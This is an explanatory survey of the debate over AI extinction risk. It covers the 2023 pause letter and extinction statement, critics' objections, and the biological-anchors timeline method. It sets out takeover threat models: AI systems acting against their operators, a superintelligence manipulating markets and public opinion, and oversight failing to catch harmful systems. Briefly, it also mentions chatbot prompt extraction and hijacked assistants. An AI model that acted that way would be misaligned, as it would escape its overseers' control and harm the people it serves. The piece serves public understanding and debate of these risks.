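# The Critics' Case Against Short AGI Timelines and the Near-Term Framing of AI Extinction Risk

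## How AI extinction risk came to be described as near-term

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. People who worried about it used to present it mainly as a problem of the far future, and argued that the size of that future made even a small risk worth attention. Between 2020 and 2023, many of them began to make a simpler claim, that AI could kill people who are alive today. Scholars of AI ethics and sceptics about forecasting were no more willing to accept this claim than the earlier one. The dispute was most intense after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause.

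### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. There is no agreed definition of AGI or test for it. Some writers require only human-level intelligence, while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) refers to systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", a much more demanding standard. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something like it will exist. Useful timelines give a probability for each year instead of a single date.

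Existential risk is the risk of extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Either outcome could result from loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop or correct them.

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Longtermists hold that protecting future generations is a key moral priority or, in the strong form of the view, the key priority. Much of their reasoning depends on how many people could live in the future. If humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber the roughly eight billion alive today, so anyone who counts them equally can value a small cut in the probability of extinction above a large benefit to the living.

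### Two meanings of "long-term"

"Long-term" can refer to when a harm would happen, or to whose interests count in judging it. The dispute runs these together constantly.

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 may object because eight billion people would die, because nobody would be born afterwards, or for both reasons. Someone who expects the catastrophe in 2190 has to base the case for acting today on people who do not exist yet, since nearly everyone now alive will be dead by then anyway. A near date therefore makes longtermism unnecessary as a premise, though it does not show whether a given person has stopped relying on it.

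The near-term framing presents AI extinction as a danger to people now alive, without appealing to distant generations. The blogger Scott Alexander and the physicist Max Tegmark have both defended it, arguing that a danger this close needs no longtermist premise. However, the definition of "existential risk" includes humanity's long-term potential, so a campaigner who drops "longtermism" but keeps "existential risk" is, strictly speaking, still talking about the distant future. Many people use the term loosely, as a synonym for "extinction".

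"Near-term" is also a poor name for the harms AI is already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, pointed out that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI systems could do significant harm within a decade, if they have not done so already. They also noted that both labels carry a judgement, because people who call their own concerns "long term" imply that they are farsighted and that those who work on "near term" problems are not.

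### The dates move closer

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work with roots in effective altruism, shared a long draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined the term, which is not quite a synonym for AGI, as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Her working test was economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. According to the summary in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she estimated when it would become cheap enough to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do.

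Cotra estimated a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled slightly different numbers, roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, but both sets fit roughly the same probability curve.

The update moved Cotra's estimates earlier, to about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was now around 2040, ten years earlier than it had been two years before. The change came partly from a lower bar, as she had come to think that AI able to automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would speed up progress towards everything else. She called the new numbers volatile and said that further large changes would not surprise her.

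Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, revised his timeline less precisely but far more publicly. University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* quotes a March 2023 CBS interview in which he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take "20 years or less". He would not completely rule out five years. When the interviewer asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, Hinton laughed, put it somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and then said that it was "not inconceivable". PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* reports that two years later he saw a good chance of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, within ten years.

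All of these dates, including Cotra's and Hinton's, are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability, not of when people will die. A reader can accept a median of 2040 for transformative AI and still think the chance of extinction is close to nil. Predicting extinction takes a separate argument about what such systems would do and whether anyone could stop them.

The near-term framing was already available before timelines shortened. Cotra's 2020 draft gave a median of 2052, which was within the expected lifetime of most people then under forty. If catastrophe were to follow soon after transformative AI, that date was near enough to support the framing without any appeal to future generations. The later revisions made the framing more urgent and probably more persuasive.

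### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to help distinguish real from synthetic material, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

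In the passage that critics responded to, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asks whether people should let AI fill the news and the internet with propaganda and falsehood, and whether they should automate every job, including the fulfilling ones. It also asks whether they should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation. Propaganda and lost jobs were ordinary subjects in AI ethics by 2023. Replacement by nonhuman minds was a subject of the AI safety literature, but the letter puts it in the same paragraph as though it were the same sort of worry.

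The letter does not contain the words "longtermism" or "extinction", and "existential risk" appears only in the titles of cited works. It gives no year for AGI, but conveys nearness through the present tense, saying that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". In their follow-up answers of 31 March, staff at the Future of Life Institute were more explicit. They assumed that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", though they acknowledged that they might be wrong.

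On its face, the letter is a clear example of the near-term framing, but that shows less about the motives behind it than defenders might like. The institute that published it included reducing existential risk among its aims, in a passage that appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. The twelve works the letter cites as research on the risks of AI include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Commenting under the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Mark Alfano complained of an "allusion to AGI and longtermism". The letter never uses the word "longtermism" and refers to AGI only once, when it mentions OpenAI's statement on "artificial general intelligence". Alfano was reading the letter in light of who had published it. Others pointed to the institute's funding. Its largest listed donor in 2021 was the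 Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Yet the same reference list opens with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticize large language models. The list also includes a survey of the ethical and social risks of language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. The letter's writers were evidently trying to draw support from both literatures.

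The signatories were just as mixed. More than 1,100 people had signed when Daily Nous reported on the letter in its first days. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565, and the total has since passed 31,000. The best known were Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, also signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, and Gary Marcus, a persistent sceptic about language models. A few early signatures were fake, including Xi Jinping's, and the institute tightened its checks.

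Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits advised on the text, but the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a signatory's views on timelines, and no evidence that the signatory was a longtermist.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter had not used the word "extinction". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of publication. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis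 (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately brief. Its organisers explained in it that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. The statement's single sentence gives no date, no probability and no account of how extinction would happen, and it doesn't mention future generations. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes the risk seem near-term without a date, since governments already treat both as threats to living citizens and people can fear them without a theory about future generations. In the press release, the organisers added that society must also address the harms AI was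 already causing. Their director, Dan Hendrycks, said that it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place, a weaker claim about timing than the word "extinction" might suggest.

### The critics

Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers whom the pause letter had cited. Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. On 31 March she and her three co-authors issued a formal reply. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, saw the extinction statement as a diversion. In a post that Goudarzi quoted, she accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract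 the public from data theft, energy use and the spread of bias.

Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, criticized the ideas behind the warnings. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they believe also drive the pursuit of AGI. In their view, people trying to build AGI and people who fear it have drawn on the same intellectual tradition.

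Newspapers tended to report this as a fight between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow and colleagues object that longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and that someone singled out by a biased police system has a safety problem in any ordinary sense of the word. They describe the two camps as stereotypes that overlap, disagree internally and leave many people out, but they do find a real underlying difference. People on the safety side generally think that uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible, while people on the ethics side think it negligibly likely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Both sides want stronger regulation and distrust the companies' promises. Winfield's signature on the pause letter is one example of how poorly the labels sort people. "Critics" and "defenders" are less misleading names for people who make or dispute particular charges, though few critics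 make all of them.

Critics argue that extinction by AI remains hypothetical whatever date is attached to it, because a forecast that AGI will arrive soon is not evidence that it would or could kill everyone. They also argue that the dates themselves rest on commercial hype and on extrapolating trends further than the evidence supports. Finally, they argue that longtermism remains influential under other names, and that people who stopped using the word kept the same commitments but presented them differently.

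## The argument that extinction risk stays hypothetical whatever its date

Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement called the risk "hypothetical", "speculative" or "imaginary", but they meant different things. Some meant that no such catastrophe has happened. Others meant that nobody has shown how it could happen, that no past event is similar enough to base a probability on, or that the risk gives regulators nothing to act on. These objections need separate answers because an earlier date for AGI affects only some of them.

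### Harms that have already happened

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, whose "Stochastic Parrots" paper the pause letter had cited, relied mainly on the contrast between the letter's "hypothetical risks" and the "actual harms" of systems already in use. Their joint statement, which the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published on 31 March, listed three harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few; synthetic media is spreading, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the supply of reliable information; and power is becoming concentrated among a few people, which worsens social inequality. They wanted the people affected by these systems to have a say, including migrants facing "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative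 systems.

They also objected to the letter's vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute had described laboratories racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. The four thought that such language makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text, lures them into trusting systems like ChatGPT, and "misattributes agency". "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They therefore asked for rules requiring companies to disclose when media is synthetic, document their training data and model architectures, and answer for their products' output. They separately blamed longtermism for the letter's priorities.

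Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong. The letter raised the issue of propaganda, and DAIR's statement endorses the letter's passage on watermarking. Their point about agency is a good one about responsibility, since a company should not be able to blame its own product, but it does not settle whether a product could escape control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system does not have to be conscious or hostile to do great damage, because the damage depends on what the system can do, what people allow it to do and what safeguards surround it. Someone can reject the phrase "digital minds", hold the builders liable and still worry about loss of control.

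Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, worked through the contrast risk by risk in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the letter that misinformation, effects on work and safety were three of the main risks of AI. In each case, they argued, it had picked a speculative version of the problem over one that was already hurting people:

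| Risk | Speculative harm in the letter | Present harm, according to Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Malicious disinformation campaigns | Careless reliance on AI tools. The news site CNET drafted 77 financial articles with one and later found errors in 41 |
| Work | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies use artists' work without paying, and workers filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for under $2 an hour |
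| Safety | Long-term existential risk | Security holes. Users had got confidential details out of nearly every chatbot released |

The last row is odd because Kapoor and Narayanan's worst examples of security risk were still forecasts in March 2023, as they acknowledged by writing "could". The examples were assistants that attackers hijack to shut down systems, and worms that spread between language models across the internet. They counted these risks as real because such risks "do not require a leap in the capabilities of the models". So they sorted harms by whether they need better AI than already exists, not strictly by whether they have occurred. That distinction is more defensible, but it makes the classification depend on the date, because a risk changes columns if the leap it requires comes.

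### A missing mechanism

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which they wrote in 2023 and revised for print in 2024. They described large language models as "text-synthesis machines" that do not understand what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy whose owner asks a question and reads an answer into whatever comes up. On this account, nothing in the machine could pursue a goal against its operators, and the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity is a "fantasy". The dangers they considered real were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

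They also called the evidence for powerful AI "junk science", citing OpenAI's own reports on GPT-4 and a Microsoft preprint that claimed to find sparks of general intelligence in the model. They fairly objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, because OpenAI would not describe the data.

The step from "no understanding" to "no danger" is weaker. A program that can carry out long tasks with access to computers and money might do harm whether or not it grasps meaning in the linguist's sense. The description also fits one generation of systems, while the extinction argument concerns later ones. Other critics did not share the premise. In their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that the models of the day arguably had some form of intelligence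 and understanding, but still considered extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

Richards and colleagues wrote that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering the environment it depends on. They argued that none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate is under human control. A superintelligent system could do without people only after mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres were fully automated, and people could intervene at each step. They called extinction a "purely hypothetical threat", though not an impossible one, and asked what would have to change to make it realistic.

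They considered autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction as one answer, and regarded building such weapons as another checkpoint. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that checkpoints would hold once a superintelligence existed. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) They argue that a system better than people at planning and persuasion could manipulate markets and public opinion and obtain whatever it lacked. This reply relies mostly on the definition of superintelligence. It shows that a system with those powers would be hard to stop, but not that anyone can build one.

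Superintelligence is usually expected to come about, if it does, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a recent restatement of the sceptical case, claims that no frontier model had ever introduced a new architectural paradigm that its creators had not supplied. This describes the record only up to December 2025, and it limits only the arguments that need superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a route to extinction that does not need it, in which people hand much of the economy and the weapons to millions of AI systems of roughly human ability and then come into conflict with them.

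Even a convincing account of how people lose control would not explain how everyone dies. Evidence for one step, Sienicki and Sienicki write, "does not automatically support the entire pathway". They point out that human populations are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, so some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

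### No past case to count from

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor turned from the risk itself to the probabilities people assign to it. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. They argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that "there is no reference class" for extinction by AI. Forecasters had tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but in their view none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

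An unprecedented event can be given a credible probability if there is a good model of what causes it. No one has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such model for AI, because the unknowns concern technical progress and governance. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist in forecasting put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

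Forecasters' track records cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart, so someone who always exaggerates very rare dangers could still have an excellent record.

Writers on the safety side concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says existing estimates rest largely on theoretical argument and expert judgement about events that have never occurred, and that no standard method exists for producing them. But without a reference class, a confident low estimate is as hard to justify as a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of justification falls on whoever wants governments to restrict people's freedom. That is a claim about political legitimacy,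 and it doesn't settle how large the risk is. They then assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader objected in a comment on the essay, such deep uncertainty should make them less sure of that claim too.

### Nothing for a regulator to act on

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the extinction statement appeared. They thought global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and questioned whether extinction from AI qualified. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the three argued, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres. But they suspected that most signatories expected runaway AI only after a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued,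 governments should concentrate on "the things we can study, understand and control", meaning existing AI, its immediate successors and the institutions around them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued on practical grounds in their reply to the pause letter. They thought a halt to training would do nothing about models already in use, so they proposed regulating AI application by application, through product safety and consumer protection. Richards and colleagues likewise found that predicting a superintelligence's manipulation tactics, however interesting, yields no concrete regulatory steps.

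The pause letter proposed outside audits, tracking of computing power and legal liability. A government could have begun on any of these in 2023, so it is not quite true that the campaigners offered regulators nothing to do. The critics' better point is that nobody can check whether such measures would control a system that does not exist yet, while a regulator can measure the effect of a rule about biased hiring software.

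Unlike the other complaints, this one depends heavily on timing. Lazar and colleagues based their argument on the expectation that runaway AI was "a way off yet", and they thought the immediate successors of existing systems were also worth governing now. If dangerous systems were two years away instead of thirty, the risk would be more urgent by their own test. They also accepted the precautionary principle of acting against possible harms before they appear, and wanted institutions that would be ready for new risks as people came to understand them.

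### The argument as a formula

None of these critics wrote the argument as an equation, but an equation shows why a nearer date might change so little:

P(extinction by year T) = P(AGI by T) × P(loss of control given AGI) × P(extinction given loss of control)

A timeline is an estimate of the first factor alone. As an invented example, if the chance of AGI by some year is 0.2, the chance of loss of control given AGI is 0.1, and the chance of extinction given loss of control is 0.3, the product is 0.006, or 0.6%. If new evidence about timelines raises the first factor to 0.6, the result triples to 1.8%. Someone who agrees about the dates but puts the chance of loss of control at 0.001 would have estimates a hundred times lower, rising from 0.006% to 0.018%. Even certainty that AGI would arrive by that year would raise that person's estimate only to 0.03%.

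AI as Normal Technology makes the same point. Some forecasters estimate AGI's requirements by assuming that it would need roughly as many computations as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that "none of this even addresses the loss-of-control question".

People who take the risk seriously multiply probabilities in the same way. Cappelen and colleagues list four things that could save humanity: technical barriers, a ban, AI systems with harmless goals, and oversight that catches the harmful ones. They then multiply the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. These figures count near-extinction and loss of human autonomy as destruction and cover a few thousand years, so they are not comparable with estimates of extinction by a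 given date. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the charge of speculation that stories of survival may be speculative too, and that a sceptic should name the barrier that will prevent destruction. Bender and Hanna name one, the inability of language models to reason, but evidence about later systems could overturn it.

The factors are largely guesswork. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which splits the risk into four component probabilities, reports no known attempt to get expert estimates of them. The result also depends on the number of factors. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warned that people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the answer, while using very few can hide how many things have to go wrong. If an analyst divided the last factor into five steps and gave each an even chance, it would fall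 from 0.3 to about 0.03 without any new evidence.

Carlsmith also treated his estimate as a lower bound, since a catastrophe can happen even if some of the premises are false. The formula here is a lower bound too, because it omits every route that does not involve both AGI and loss of control. One such route is the "rogue human" with AI's assistance, whom Lazar and colleagues considered a more likely and earlier danger. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter cited against her wishes, had argued that existing AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

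### Whether less time means more danger

The formula supports the critics only if the later factors stay the same when the date changes, and they may not. AGI in 2030 would leave seventy years before 2100 in which control could fail, compared with ten for AGI in 2090. More importantly, an earlier date could leave less time to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

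Short timelines have already affected research plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, treats very capable AI before 2030 as plausible, so it concentrates on measures that developers can add to current systems and leaves more foundational research out of its scope. If that research turns out to be necessary, a short timeline will have raised the second factor.

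Suppose that the lost preparation time doubles the chance of losing control in the invented example, from 0.1 to 0.2. The risk of extinction rises from 0.6% to 3.6%, six times the original figure instead of three. For the person who started at 0.001, the same doubling gives an extinction risk of 0.036%. The reply about preparation is therefore strong against someone who already finds loss of control fairly likely, but it has almost no effect on someone who finds it fanciful.

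It also assumes that safety research works. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable AI and safety research. In one scenario, the chance of irreversible loss of control is 75% if the laboratory develops AI at full speed. The chance falls to 8% if the laboratory first works only on safety, then follows its original development schedule late and puts the spare computing power into safety. Both figures are hypothetical. The 75% is a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Delay can also increase the risk in the model, because each month that a capable system is in use adds some danger, and only productive safety research can offset the extra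 months. Gan's scenario starts after AI has automated software engineering, so it is more about how fast development proceeds from that point than about when that point arrives.

### Preventing what has never happened

Defenders also reject "it has not happened" as a reason for inaction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Reuters that it was sensible to consider black swan events, which appear unlikely but would be devastating. Prevention always concerns things that have not happened, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Swoboda and colleagues add that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets one chance to respond correctly. Several critics accept this point. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that by the time concrete evidence exists "it may be too late", and Richards and colleagues wanted some research on extinction to continue.

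On its own, though, the principle would justify preparing for anything. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an alien invasion, which governments spend little to prepare for, and few people think them reckless. Evidence about the steps that come before extinction could distinguish AI from aliens, above all evidence about whether AI systems act against their operators and whether the operators can stop them. Such evidence can exist before any extinction, and it would count against Bender and Hanna's claim that there is no mechanism, but it could not satisfy someone whose only objection is that extinction has not happened.

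## The argument that timeline forecasts rest on hype and extrapolation

In the formula above, a timeline supplies only the chance of AGI by a given year, and critics doubted that number too. Forecasts made from 2020 to 2023 that AGI would come soon rested mainly on Cotra's model, a survey of AI researchers, GPT-4's test results, and predictions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and receive scores for accuracy. Cotra certainly extrapolated, but the accusation of hype fits the test results better because they came from companies with products to sell.

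### The biological anchors method

Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative AI model. She focused on computation because she thought it was the main bottleneck and because it can be measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody knows how many FLOP such a model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it had taken to produce a brain.

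That question has several possible answers, which she called biological anchors. Three assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain but differ in its "horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. The sizes and weights below come from *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
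|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
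| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. (In his Astral Codex Ten summary, Alexander lists the short horizon at 20% and the long one at 15%.) The evolution figure is based on treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford this much computation. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. She assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

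A simplified calculation shows how the method produces a date. At 2020 prices, the medium-horizon anchor would cost $300 quadrillion. By 2025, cheaper chips and better algorithms would each have cut that by a factor of four, to about $19 quadrillion, or 19 million times the $1 billion that a laboratory would then be willing to spend. After that, the three trends together shrink the gap by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so it closes after roughly 19 years, in 2044. Cotra used a probability distribution for each anchor and put limits on the trends, which gave a spread of dates with a median around 2050.

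### How far an error moves the date

An estimate that runs from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ sounds too vague to be of any use. However, when computation grows exponentially, being wrong by a large factor costs only a modest number of years:

years of error = log(error factor) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two years. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than Cotra thought, developers need three more tenfold increases, so the date is six years later. It is six years earlier if the requirement is 1,000 times lower. With the slower growth in the calculation above, the shift is seven to eight years.

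Alexander tested this by changing several inputs at once. He shifted weight between the anchors, cut the maximum spending to a tenth of Cotra's figure, slowed economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

A factor-of-two error in the growth rate changes the forecast more than a factor-of-1,000 error about the brain. If the three trends close the gap half as fast, the 19 years in the simplified calculation become 37, and 2044 becomes 2062. Yet Cotra had studied the growth rate least. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her as writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a single paper on image recognition.

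*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, focuses on the same weakness. It points out that Cotra used a single number for each trend, so her doubts about the trends never reached the final distribution. It also puts the chance that her hardware forecast was too optimistic at about 80%, because prices had recently been halving every three to four years. One reader added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double, so if the trend continued, factories would absorb all of world output by around 2080. Another replied that each factory also produces far more than its predecessors did, which keeps the cost per chip steady.

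When she shared the report, Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux". She also published conservative and aggressive versions, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* compares. The median date for transformative AI is 2090 in the conservative version and 2040 in the aggressive one. The chance of it arriving by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in Cotra's best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

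### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to found the field of AI safety research, was one of the harshest critics of the anchors, even though he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did. He observed that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought AI would differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy, so we can't infer how much computation AI needs from how much the brain uses.

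Yudkowsky also cited a precedent from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's processing power, extrapolated the growth of computers, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2008 computers reached the power he had projected, but there was no human-level AI. Alexander made up a sillier example, in which a Victorian notices that the moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ships, and predicts space travel in the year ships become as big as the moon, which is 2052 with a little fudging.

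Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Cotra's report, replied that computation, unlike wattage, had proved useful as a measure. AI systems had improved fairly regularly as developers used more computation, and had begun to do well at vision and speech at about the time their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. This is a decent reason to prefer FLOP to watts, but it does not show that the trend will continue all the way to AGI. Karnofsky conceded on his blog, Cold Takes, that setting up the trial and error by which a system could learn to do science might be "prohibitively difficult", however cheap the computation.

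He granted most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful for setting limits. If even the very demanding anchors become affordable this century, anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away has to explain what else will delay it. The blogger nostalgebraist thought this exposed the method's weakness, because a model that assumes decades of exponential growth in computing will predict enough computation for almost anything. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that calculating what follows from them is still worthwhile. Both points can be right, since the report's value depends on how long one expects the growth to last.

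Yudkowsky's last complaint was that people always predict AI about thirty years ahead, a pattern known as Platt's Law. Cotra's forecast of 2052 was thirty-two years away when she made it. Matthew Barnett, a forecasting researcher, checked the pattern against a collection of past predictions and found that it fit poorly, though it fit better once he excluded predictions later than 2100. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thought the comparison did little to undermine the report.

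### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

In the spring of 2023, campaigners often said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology used the claim in a widely watched talk, and Tegmark repeated it. The claim came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI.

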